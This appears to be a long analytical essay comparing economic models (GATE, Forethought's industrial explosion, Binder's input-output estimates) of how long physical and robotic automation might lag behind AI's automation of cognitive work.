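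The figure for all tasks comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed to train a transformative AI from "biological anchors" such as the human brain and evolution. An estimate based on the brain can cover the control of hands, since brains do that too, but not the difficulty of making them. Davidson assumed 10³⁶ FLOP for cognitive tasks alone, so GATE's figure for all tasks is only about three times as high. In the same units it is nearer 40 times as high, because Davidson measures effective compute by 2020 software and GATE by 2025 software. That extra margin comes from the choice of base year, not from any allowance for physical work.

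AI can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when it runs. In GATE, up to 100,000 times as much runtime compute can replace 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the training run only has to reach 10³⁴ FLOP for full automation. This lowers the training needed for every task above C_start by the same factor, so the distances between those tasks stay the same.

Harder tasks also need more compute to run. With tasks numbered from 0 to 1, a digital worker on task i needs at least 10^(15+9i) FLOP a year. *GATE* bases the requirement for the easiest task on software that reads printed characters, and for the hardest on a human brain, with a margin of one or two orders of magnitude. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. With 2025 software, one H100 could run about 7,500 digital workers on task 0.4, but only 15 on task 0.7. A single digital worker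 on the hardest task would need 33 chips, which would cost about a million dollars at *GATE*'s price of about $30,000 each. A task that AI can do only by thinking for longer needs up to 100,000 times more compute than these minimums, until AI is trained enough to do it without the extra thinking.

### A plumber without a body

GATE includes neither robots nor the cost of building them, so if plumbing is at 0.7 on its scale, a digital plumber needs only about $2,000 worth of chips. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the model leaves out bottlenecks such as the need for robotics. It also does not specify which tasks AI will automate first. The post that introduced *GATE* acknowledges the assumption that "disembodied AIs can perfectly substitute human labor across all tasks", when in practice they would probably need equipment such as robots.

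GATE doesn't distinguish between cognitive and manual tasks, an omission the paper calls "particularly consequential". AI has advanced more slowly in the physical world, and a digital worker there may need different inputs. Epoch AI left the distinction out because it would make the model harder to solve and because good estimates of robotics costs and productivity don't exist. The paper also warns that leaving data out of the model could make it predict automation too early, especially for tasks that AI has to learn in the real world, where data is expensive to collect.

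Robots could count as part of K, the general stock of capital, and GATE limits how fast K can grow. Doubling the world's $450 trillion of capital in one year would cost $675 trillion, about six years of world output, because building that quickly raises the price by half. (Epoch AI's documentation overstates this friction, giving an example in which about 70% of investment is lost when the equation implies about 27%.) But K supports all work equally, so GATE can't represent an economy with plenty of office buildings and too few robots. If the amount of work on every task rose tenfold and nobody built any new machines, output would still rise 4.5-fold.

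A modeller could add the missing constraint by labelling some tasks as physical and capping the number of digital workers on them at the number of robots. That would also require an equation for how fast people or machines can build robots.

### If the physical tasks come last

Without changing the model, a user can still read a physical lag into it by assuming where the physical tasks fall in the order. Suppose they are the last 60%. AI can already do 10% of tasks at the start, so the cognitive work still to come is another 30%. Automating it takes a third of the gap, or about two orders of magnitude, and is complete near 10^32.5 FLOP. The physical tasks take the remaining four orders of magnitude. (One definition in the paper measures the gap from 20% automation instead of 10%, which would make this about four and a half.)

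The lag is then the time effective compute takes to grow by a factor of about 10,000. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and software improves at GATE's initial rate of 70% a year, the lag is a little over four years. Without the software gains, it would be nearly six years. Both rates vary in GATE, since rising output pays for more chips, while research slows as it nears its limits. For example, once software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025, the limit alone halves its rate of improvement.

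The compute assumptions matter more for the length of the lag than for when it begins:

| Assumptions | Automation starts rising | First 40% complete | Distance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_all at 10³³, gap fraction 0.4 | 10^30.1 FLOP | 10^31.1 FLOP | 1.9 orders of magnitude |
| Defaults | 10^30.6 FLOP | 10^32.5 FLOP | 4.0 orders of magnitude |
| C_all at 10⁴¹, gap fraction 0.8 | 10^28.8 FLOP | 10^32.8 FLOP | 8.2 orders of magnitude |

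At one order of magnitude a year, the last column also gives the lag in years, so GATE's parameter ranges allow a lag of about two to eight years.

On this reading of GATE, the lag oddly depends on the share of tasks that are physical and not on how hard they are, because the share of tasks automated rises linearly with orders of magnitude of effective compute. With the default settings, each additional ten percentage points of physical tasks adds two thirds of an order of magnitude, so the lag is two orders of magnitude if 30% of tasks are physical and 5.3 if 80% are. Representing Erdil's argument that dexterity is unusually hard for AI would require a different curve.

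The order of physical and cognitive tasks on the scale is also entirely the user's assumption. If the two kinds are mixed evenly, AI finishes automating both at about the same time and there is hardly any lag. GATE produces the same growth path whichever order the user assumes, because the model doesn't distinguish physical tasks from cognitive ones.

The single scale is probably least reliable at the far end, where this example puts the physical tasks. The paper cites work by Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph showing that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Full automation in GATE takes a training run of about 10³⁰ actual operations even if software reaches its default limit, which puts it within that range.

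### Growth before any physical work is automated

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, June 2025) reports that, in GATE runs with the default settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, at 30% a year, requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. If physical tasks are automated last, growth can therefore pass 20% before any of them are automated.

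Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how weak the bottlenecks were. They then switched on all three of GATE's optional constraints. One makes research ten times less rewarding, to reflect that companies can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes investors uncertain about how far automation can go, and the third prevents displaced workers from changing tasks. Output still grew by 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak, and growth still became explosive around full automation.

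These growth rates come from simulations in which automation keeps advancing, and much of the growth depends on that advance. The rates therefore don't apply to an economy where automation has stalled until robots are available. With 30% of tasks automated, abundant AI, and capital growing as fast as output, GATE's production function gives 20% growth only if AI takes over about another five percentage points of all tasks each year.

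The same function gives an upper limit on output during a pause at 40%. With today's stock of capital, unlimited AI could at most roughly double output from GATE's starting point, where AI does 10% of tasks. If capital grew in proportion, the limit would be 2.8 times the starting output. If workers couldn't change tasks, these limits would fall to 1.5 and 1.9 times. Nothing else in GATE could raise output much further during the pause, because general productivity is constant and the population grows by only 0.25% a year.

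The result that explosive growth survives strong bottlenecks also depends on AI eventually doing every task, since ρ stops mattering once no human tasks remain. But ρ matters a great deal during a pause. Setting it to −5, the bottom of GATE's range, lowers the 2.8-fold limit to 1.6-fold.

The model's investment figures are even harder to believe. GATE's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 125 times what Epoch AI estimates that major AI firms spent in 2024. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI would capture under full automation, so reaching full automation sooner is worth an enormous amount. They take the gap between modeled and actual spending as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but they aren't certain what explains it. One possible reason they list is uncertainty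 about the cost of automating physical tasks. This reason seems strong, because the $50 trillion includes pay for physical work, and investors who expect robots to arrive late should value that portion less.

### What the investor-uncertainty option represents

GATE's option for investor uncertainty lets the user specify several possible upper limits on the share of tasks AI can ever do, and how likely investors think each one is. This looks like a way to model a physical lag, because it introduces the possibility that automation stops. Potlogea and Ho had investors assign a 50% chance to a limit of 30% and a 50% chance to no limit.

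But AI goes past 30% in the simulation, because the option changes only what investors believe about the limit. The true limit is always the highest one on the list, in this case 100%. Investors hold back at first, which delays automation. Once AI passes 30%, they know the lower limit was wrong and become certain that full automation is possible. The 12% growth at 40% automation therefore comes after their doubts are gone. In a real physical lag, investors would see automation stall and might become more pessimistic.

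The user can impose a real limit on automation, for example at 80% of tasks, by making investors completely certain of it. Epoch AI finds that if the limit is high enough, the path up to it is usually similar to the path without one. But people then keep doing the remaining tasks permanently, however much computing power the world builds, so if the limit is used to represent physical work, the lag never ends.

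Representing a temporary lag would require a curve that levels off once AI has automated the cognitive tasks and later rises again. The paper notes that GATE can use any curve relating effective compute to automation, so a modeller could use one like this. The flat stretch would still end only when effective compute reached a certain level, so building more chips would shorten it and a shortage of motors or batteries would have no effect.

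### Objections from both sides

Potlogea and Ho report opposite criticisms of GATE. Skeptics object that it leaves out robotics, the slow spread of new technology and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers consider it far too conservative, because it doesn't allow AI to improve its own software very rapidly without a huge increase in world output, and it leaves out general productivity growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should be optimistic about growth but only moderately confident. They also worry that adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable would amount to choosing the answer in advance.

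That worry is sensible for vague bottlenecks, but robots are different because physical work is a large, roughly measurable share of paid work, and a model that automates it without equipment leaves out a necessary input. The opposing criticisms also don't cancel out. Leaving out robots makes the model predict growth too early, while leaving out productivity growth makes a pause look more static than it would be, since AI could use the time to design better machines.

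The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin reviewed GATE in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. GATE's default forecast for 2027 is 23% growth, and they put the chance of that at around one in a thousand. Potlogea and Ho also consider it extremely unlikely. Benzell pointed out that growth on this scale would need large gains even from people who mine by hand in sub-Saharan Africa, and Fradkin added that someone would have to build all the robots. Benzell still got 10% growth in 2030 when he chose the highest compute requirement the website allows. He thought a useful model should also be able to show a future without a takeoff.

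Both reviewers distrusted the automation curve. When Fradkin lowered the gap fraction from 55% to 40%, the surge in growth moved back by a year, but he thought nobody had much idea of the right value. Benzell objected to using one elasticity for every pair of tasks, which implies that hedge trimming is as good a substitute for bus driving as it is for any other job. He also suggested making the land and resources input a strong complement to everything else, so that scarce physical inputs would hold back growth more as other things became abundant. This change would bring GATE closer to representing a physical bottleneck, but one that robots could not remove.

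By 2026, Epoch AI had not added robotics to the documented model. Its article *How close is AI to taking my job*, written about a year after GATE's release, says the model has more than 40 parameters and a "clunky" method of finding solutions. The documentation keeps the default of 10^36.5 FLOP for all tasks. It lists this figure, the gap fraction, and the returns to research on chips and software among the inputs that matter most. It recommends using GATE for broad patterns, not precise numbers.

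Epoch AI also published a mostly admiring review by the economist Ben Golub. He praised the treatment of chips and software, particularly that only software improvements help existing chips, and recommended publication in a leading economics journal. His main reservation about the predictions was that ρ is fixed. AI that helps experienced workers today might supervise or replace them later, so how well people and AI substitute for each other should change as AI improves. He also wanted more discussion of new tasks, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs, which could keep adding human work while AI automates existing tasks.

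Golub's only substantive disagreement was with the idea that an economy can accumulate digital workers. People can start and stop copies of an AI at will, so he argued that an economy instead accumulates ideas, software and specialised physical capital. For office work the distinction is mostly a matter of wording, because the specialised capital is chips, which GATE already tracks. Automating a plumber's work also requires robots, which can accumulate only as fast as factories can make them.

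## Forethought's industrial explosion and the alternative of a fixed lag

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is about the robot factories missing from GATE. Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, wrote it with Rose Hadshar at Forethought, which calls it a rough research note. The title refers to a feedback loop in which robots build factories that make more and better robots. Davidson and Hadshar compare this loop with the more familiar "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

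### Why robots come later and multiply more slowly

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate cognitive work first. The most important cognitive tasks, such as AI research, are less varied than physical work. They also come with records of how people do them, such as documents and meeting notes, and are free of most real-world friction.

They also expect the industrial explosion to be slower once it starts, partly because robots improve more slowly than AI. Computation per dollar doubles about every two years, and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that robot costs take one to four years to halve. This range comes from Goldman Sachs, which forecast that robot costs would fall by 15% to 20% a year and later estimated that they had fallen by 40%. If the later figure is right, the difference is modest, with robots halving in cost about every 16 months and AI about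 every eight, counting both chips and algorithms.

Their other argument, which doesn't depend on these rates, is that robots take longer to scale up than AI. Once a developer has trained a powerful AI, the developer can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would still need years to build millions of them. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI takes to train. This delay would remain even if AI could finish all robotics research overnight.

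### People directed by AI

Physical output could still grow quickly before good robots exist, because AI can direct people using only cognitive ability. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI monitors workers through phones or other sensors they carry and advises each of them in real time. It also redesigns the processes of whole factories and adjusts the plans of large projects as the work proceeds.

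They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years:

| Source of the gain | Rise in output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Displaced office workers take manual jobs |
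| All three | About 10 times | The factors multiply to 12 |

The figure for workers assumes that productivity is normally distributed, with the "best" worker three standard deviations above the mean. In online comments on the paper, David Manheim objected that a few workers may be many times better than the rest, which could make the gain much larger. But advice through an earpiece may not be enough to bring an average welder up to that level. For firms, Davidson and Hadshar use only two standard deviations, because better planning can't quickly replace a firm's old equipment.

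The doubling of the manual workforce looks too high for the world as a whole. Dingel and Neiman estimate that 37% of American workers could work from home. If they all took manual jobs, the manual workforce would grow by 59%. Worldwide, the International Labour Organization's estimate of 18% implies growth of only 22%, which would reduce the tenfold gain to about sevenfold. Some displaced workers would also choose not to work rather than take manual jobs.

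AI-directed labour allows much more output during the physical lag, though it doesn't shorten the lag by itself, since machines still can't do the work. In the task-based production function, when AI is abundant, the human tasks set a ceiling on output, so making people six times as productive at those tasks raises the ceiling sixfold. (The factor of 2 for extra workers is left out because the formula for the ceiling already moves displaced workers into the remaining tasks.) If physical work is 54% of the economy and ρ is −0.5, the ceiling rises from about 6 times today's output to about 38 times. Machines, energy and materials would have to keep pace, and Davidson's earlier model gives reason to think they might not.

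This is a level effect, but it could happen very fast. A tenfold rise over five years means growth of 58% a year, and a tenfold rise in less than about nine years exceeds the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Explosive growth could therefore begin and end within the physical lag without any improvement in robots. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the pace depends on regulation and on how well people adapt, and that workers might give up some freedom in exchange for the extra productivity.

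### Robot factories and nanotechnology

People can only work so efficiently, so demand for physical work would eventually make it worth developing robots that replace them. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen gradually, with people keeping the tasks at which they have the greatest advantage. They imagine many factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the whole system could reproduce itself, rather than a humanoid robot that assembles its own copy. They estimate that such a system could double in size about once a year with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to run it.

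Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. If the cost of making a robot halves, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. In other industries, costs fall as total production rises, a pattern called an experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar infer from these curves that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for the growth rate to double once.

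For the economy as a whole, Forethought uses a figure of three doublings for each halving of the doubling time. If the number of robots starts out doubling every year, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take half a year each, and so on. After 18 doublings, or just under six years, the doubling time is less than a week and there are about 260,000 times as many robots as at the start. Reaching the same doubling time would take about two years if it halved after every doubling, and about ten if it halved after every five.

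This calculation assumes that all of the robot economy's output goes into building more robots. Davidson pointed out in the discussion that people reinvest only about 20% of output today. At that rate, every doubling would take five times as long, so the six years would become 30. How much people choose to reinvest rather than consume could therefore matter as much as the technology.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build almost any kind of structure, down to the scale of atoms. Smaller things are generally faster to build because they have more surface for their volume and can take in material faster. Davidson and Hadshar use the doubling times of organisms to estimate how fast such machines might eventually multiply. Bacteria can double in hours but may be too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days, while rats take about six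 weeks. Davidson and Hadshar settle on an estimate of days or weeks.

They originally called the fly's doubling time an upper bound on speed. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution didn't necessarily produce the fastest possible design, just as vehicles can go faster than cheetahs. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but replied that a fly's doubling time could also be too optimistic, since flies can't make the machines that make everything else.

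The paper also extends the experience curves until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, enough to run 100 trillion robots if each uses as much power as a human body. At that point the doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the curve. The last result is absurd, which is a good reason not to trust the curves over nine orders of magnitude.

### A set number of years, or research that AI speeds up

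Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply once AI can control them as well as people control their own bodies. They give no figure for how long it takes to get there after AI has mastered cognitive work. A modeller who needs one can simply assume a fixed lag:

date of capable robots = date of cognitive automation + L

L is the lag in years. The alternative is to make robotics progress depend on research effort, which AI multiplies. In a simple version:

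L = R × ( h + (1 − h) / N^λ )

R is the robotics progress still needed when AI masters cognitive work, measured in years at today's pace. N is the factor by which AI multiplies research labour. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. At λ = 1, ten times the labour makes progress ten times as fast, while at λ = 0.5 it makes progress about three times as fast. The share h is the fraction of the R years that more research labour can't shorten, such as time spent waiting to see whether a gearbox survives a year of use.

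Suppose ten years of progress remain:

| Share that AI can't speed up (h) | 10 times the labour, λ = 1 | 100 times, λ = 1 | 10 times, λ = 0.5 | 100 times, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 5 weeks | 3.2 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 years | 5.5 years |

With no fixed share, going from 10 to 100 times the labour cuts the wait from a year to weeks. If half the work can't go faster, the same increase shortens a wait of five and a half years by about five months. A modeller who expects AI to supply an enormous amount of research labour therefore needs a good estimate of the fixed share, h, much more than of the labour multiple, N.

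A fixed lag of five years gives nearly the same answer as the research model with h at 50% and plenty of AI. The two models differ when the date of cognitive automation changes, because in the research model a later date means a shorter lag. Suppose robotics needs ten more years of ordinary research, and AI automates cognitive work in five. Half of that research will be done by then, so with h at 20% and ten times the labour, the lag is 1.4 years, instead of the 2.8 it would be if AI automated cognitive work today. If AI takes ten years or more, there is no lag. Bringing cognitive automation forward by a year therefore brings robots forward by only about nine months in the research model, compared with a full year under a fixed lag.

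The share h isn't fixed either. Collecting data adds much less to it if a laboratory has 20,000 robots working in parallel than if it has 20. Tests that must run one after another are harder to speed up. AI-directed human labour could help with both, because people can build test rigs and run trials around the clock, and recordings of their work might provide some of the data on manual skills that robots lack.

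There is also an economic reason to expect N to be large. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that without robots, the intelligence explosion gradually stops once there is little left for extra thinking to improve. At that point another chip earns less than it costs, and robotics becomes the most profitable use for AI labour.

The research model has its own omission. It gives the date when someone has designed a good enough robot, so a modeller has to add the time it takes to build enough of them. Davidson and Hadshar's experience curves cover part of this, but they link improvement to the number of robots built, so extra AI researchers don't directly change the result.

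Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, argued in the discussion that a superintelligent AI would need fewer production runs to learn the same lesson, which would make the curve steeper. Davidson first answered that an AI that learns ten times as much from each robot gains a single head start and then follows the same curve. On the three-doubling curve above, that would cut six years to about three. Kokotajlo replied that modern engineers can build a working rope bridge at the first attempt, while earlier cultures might have succeeded only after a thousand failures. Davidson accepted that a series of such gains could look like a permanently steeper curve. Neither had data from robots. The paper has only one estimate for robots, from an investment firm that didn't publish its raw data.

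### What the published scenarios assume

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has no fixed lag. In its "race" ending, an AI company starts using a superintelligent system called Agent-5 internally in November 2027. During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones for new factories and waive most regulations there. Agent-5 directs displaced workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, "instructing humans in every detail of factory construction". Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

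That leaves about 13 months to invent the robots and build the factories. In the scenario, the copies of Agent-5 experience a century in the first half of 2028, which would make research about 200 times faster. With ten years of robotics progress remaining, the research model gives a lag of under a year only if h is below about 10%. *AI 2027* therefore assumes either that robotics is nearly finished by 2027 or that trials and data collection are a very small part of the remaining work.

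The production of a million robots a month in *AI 2027* is equally ambitious. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that pace, they would make roughly a million in all of 2028. The *AI 2027* figure includes other kinds of robots, so the comparison is loose, but the scenario clearly depends on superintelligence raising production faster than this trend.

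Kokotajlo has since described much the same sequence. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, he expects superintelligent AI to create a robot economy within months by converting car factories, possibly with AI coaching unskilled workers as an intermediate step. He estimated that Davidson and Hadshar's path was perhaps two to four times slower than *AI 2027*'s. Davidson thought the two weren't far apart.

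The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since revised its timelines, in December 2025 and in April and August 2026. In July 2026 it also released *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If the lag from *AI 2027* still held, superintelligence in 2030 would lead to mass production of robots in about 2031.

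In the delayed path of *AI 2040*, robots transform the economy years before superintelligence exists, which reverses the usual order. A treaty between governments, rather than a shortage of research, limits robot production, yet world output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70% a year. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that only 8% of Americans do paid work by the middle of the decade. Some people may stop working because the scenario includes a dividend for every citizen, but growth this fast is hard to imagine unless machines do most physical work.

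*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, from November 2025, also has robots arriving before the main acceleration. It predicts that household robots in 2028 to 2030 will be about as reliable and widespread as Waymo's driverless taxis were in 2025. Such robots would still be far from doing nearly all physical tasks, but the prediction supports the assumption that R shrinks while cognitive automation is under way.

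| Scenario | Superintelligence or takeoff | Robots | What sets their pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Late 2027 | A million a month by the end of 2028 | Research by superintelligence, then factory building |
| *AI 2040*, without a deal | 2030 | About 2031, if the earlier lag holds | As in *AI 2027* |
| *AI 2040*, with a deal | 2040 | Very widespread by the mid-2030s, judging by growth | Negotiated limits on production |
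| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | About 2032 | Fairly reliable household robots in 2028 to 2030 | Gradual improvement before takeoff |
| *The Industrial Explosion* | No date | Doubling about once a year at first | Physical capital and experience |

None of these models simply adds a fixed number of years for physical automation. The closest to a long fixed lag is a forecast in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. It concerns AI that could maintain and expand its own physical base without people. Lee's median is 50 years, because he expects work in the physical world to take much longer than software. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report supplied GATE's compute estimate, thinks such AI is more likely than not within ten years. Self-sufficiency requires more than the end of the physical lag, since it includes mining quartz and etching chips, so Lee's forecast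 is compatible with capable robots arriving well before AI is self-sufficient.

### Whether AI is speeding up robotics yet

Few studies directly measure how much AI speeds up robotics research, and most of the evidence comes from other fields. 80,000 Hours cites a finding that scientists who used AI published about 30% more papers in 2024 than similar scientists who didn't. It puts the productivity gain for researchers at leading AI companies at perhaps 3% to 30%. If AI made 80% of the work in robotics research 30% faster and left the other 20% unchanged, ten years of progress would still take about eight.

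Those figures are probably out of date, since Binder's account of AI-written code at the leading AI companies suggests a larger effect by 2026. Robotics researchers also write a lot of code, for simulations and motor control, so they should benefit too. But faster coding doesn't necessarily reduce the time they spend repairing a broken robot hand.

Robots are getting cheaper and more numerous. Goldman Sachs estimated a 40% annual fall in costs, about twice its earlier forecast. Humanoid production is doubling every six months, whereas the world's stock of robots of all kinds last took six years to double. Larger production runs and cheaper parts could explain both trends without any contribution from AI researchers. A better test of that contribution would compare how long robotics teams take to get a new skill working with and without AI assistance, including the time spent on hardware.

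### Objections and replies

In the most detailed criticism in the discussion, one commenter argued that a surge in demand for robots would sharply raise energy and mineral prices, and that new mines take too long to help. Getting from exploration to a feasible project usually takes over a decade, followed by nearly two years of planning and permits and more than two and a half of construction. Davidson answered that the one-year doubling time estimate already includes the cost of obtaining materials, because it covers everything that physical capital produces, including mines. He also asked how much of the delay is red tape, and how much faster the work could go with robots working day and night and ten times the budget.

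That reply is reasonable about cost but weaker about time. Today's prices reflect mines opened years ago, and the first few doublings would have to rely on those mines. Davidson and Hadshar note that resource shortages have never capped economic growth. Another commenter roughly estimated that this history covers growth of four to five orders of magnitude over 10,000 years. On that record, a resource bottleneck would be surprising within the next tenfold increase, but much less surprising within the next thousandfold. The gains from AI-directed labour fall within the tenfold range, but sustained doubling by robot factories would soon exceed it.

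A similar objection is that a solar-powered factory can't double in less time than its panels take to generate the energy used to make them, which is one to four years for today's panels. Others replied that fusion or better panels could remove the limit, and that duckweed doubles within days on sunlight alone. These replies support the claim about eventual speed, but the one-year estimate assumes today's technology, so the objection still applies to it.

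Several readers instead thought the paper too cautious, because a superintelligent AI might go straight to nanotechnology or engineered organisms and never need humanoid robots. Davidson explained that the paper assumes abundant AI only at the level of top human experts, but he granted some chance of skipping the robot stage. A modeller who takes that possibility seriously should treat the physical lag as a wide distribution with some probability of a very short delay, which a single value of L or R cannot represent.

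In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger for physical industry than for software. 80,000 Hours gives a reason for this. Software progress reinforces itself only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms, which is uncertain. Robot factories don't need such discoveries, because output can grow with the stock of machines. This answers doubts about whether the loop would continue once started, but leaves open when it would start.

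Davidson and MacAskill still argue for weekly doubling times and discuss natural resources as a limit. They now call the middle stage "autonomous replicators", a broader term than robot factories. They also suggest that authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion and could win it even after losing the race to build advanced AI. If so, the physical lag could differ between countries with the same AI, and a single global figure would hide this.

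A listener raised a problem with the idea that AI could run such an economy without market prices. AI might work out better than any carpenter what it takes to make a chair, but prices also reveal what people want and how much pay they would accept for work such as digging trenches. The problem is most serious for AI-directed labour, because the tenfold estimate relies on millions of former office workers agreeing to do manual jobs. In *AI 2027*, very high salaries and shares in the new companies lure them.

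## How fast a robot workforce could be built

People directed by AI can do the physical work for a while, but the physical lag ends only when there are enough machines to replace them. If software already let robots do most manual work, the remaining task would be to manufacture enough robots. Davidson and Hadshar, like Binder, calculate how fast a fully automated economy could double in size. Denain and Rivière instead ask how many robots ordinary companies could be making by 2030.

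### What a factory makes in a year

An appendix to *The Industrial Explosion* has two rough calculations of the initial robot doubling time.

The calculation that Davidson and Hadshar trust more compares the value factories add each year with what the factories are worth. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year by making new equipment, it can reproduce itself in a year. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines, which gives about two years. (The paper prints both figures as billions, but the ratio is the same.) They then guess that very capable AI managers could cut the time by a factor of two to four. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the labour costs the calculation omits, and settle on a year or less. Without the guess about AI managers, the estimate would stay near two years.

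One cross-check on the doubling time is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the pace would earn $240,000 a year and cost about $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost assumes existing factories whose owners spread the expense over perhaps ten years. If the robots need new factories every year, each year's output has to cover roughly ten times as much construction. New factories also take one to two years to build, and doubling in five months would mean finishing them in weeks. These corrections lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and free AI labour brings it back to about one year.

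Binder calculates an even shorter payback of six weeks, for a $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour. Paybacks this short are good evidence that companies would want robots, but poor evidence of how fast the robot workforce could double, because they depend on today's wages, not on how long it takes to build the mines, mills and machine tools that robots require.

At the end of the appendix, Davidson and Hadshar are less definite than in the main text, putting the initial doubling time at "a few years". They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

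### The input-output calculation

The ratio for manufacturing leaves out the equipment that a factory's suppliers need, such as power stations and mines. Binder includes this equipment using input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from the others.

A two-industry economy shows how the method works. Machine shops make machines out of metal, and a mill makes the metal. To make one machine a year, a shop needs one machine in place and two tons of metal. The mill needs one machine for every four tons it produces in a year. With 100 machines in the shops, the economy makes 100 new machines a year and uses 200 tons of metal, so the mill needs 50 machines and the total stock is 150. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, the net gain is 85 machines, or 57% of the stock. At that rate, the stock doubles in 1.2 years if new machines are put to work immediately.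 Leaving out the mill would give a shorter doubling time.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of technical posts from 2026, does this for about 400 industries at once. The equation is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output. A gives the materials and services each industry uses up, D gives the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment and buildings it needs to produce a given output. The growth rate g is the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together when nobody consumes anything. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate.

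Binder uses tables from 2017 and assumes that every industry keeps its methods from that year, with robots and computers in place of people. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it doesn't go home. The result depends on how many hours factories run and on which further costs Binder adds:

| Costs included, cumulatively | Factories run as they do now | Factories run around the clock, with stops for maintenance |
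|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and chips cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining needs twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Buildings and equipment take time to install | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's headline estimate of roughly a year therefore applies to an economy that reinvests everything in its own growth. Binder argues that competition between countries would keep reinvestment high, which is plausible in an arms race but less so if the economy's owners want to enjoy their wealth.

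The cost of robots matters more than Binder's essay suggests. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly change the growth rate. In the technical version, the same increase lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years with factories running around the clock, which is still very fast. A coarser version for 18 rich countries, excluding two with unreliable data, gives similar results, with an average doubling time of 1.3 years and the slowest, Germany's, at 1.8.

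In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets production methods change and gets doubling times of four to eight months. Offices and driver's cabs disappear, and cheaper machines that wear out sooner replace ones that last 30 years. Some industries return to methods from 1947, which used more workers and less equipment. Each change makes sense if labour is nearly free, but Binder is unsure how large most of the gains would be.

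Binder and Forethought both estimate about a year, but their estimates are not fully independent, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their factory calculation, and Binder's series builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt. Both estimates also use American data on the value of factories and their output.

### Starting from today's economy

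These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has many restaurants and houses but few machine tools, so the first doubling is much slower.

In the two-industry economy, suppose that 120 of the 150 machines make consumer goods that people won't give up. The other 30 make machines and metal, and they turn out 20 new machines a year. In the first year, 15 of the 150 wear out, so the stock grows by only five, or about 3%. If all five go into making more machines, growth speeds up. The total stock doubles after 5.1 years, again 1.9 years later, and a third time after another 1.5 years. The doubling time gradually approaches the 1.2 years that the technology allows.

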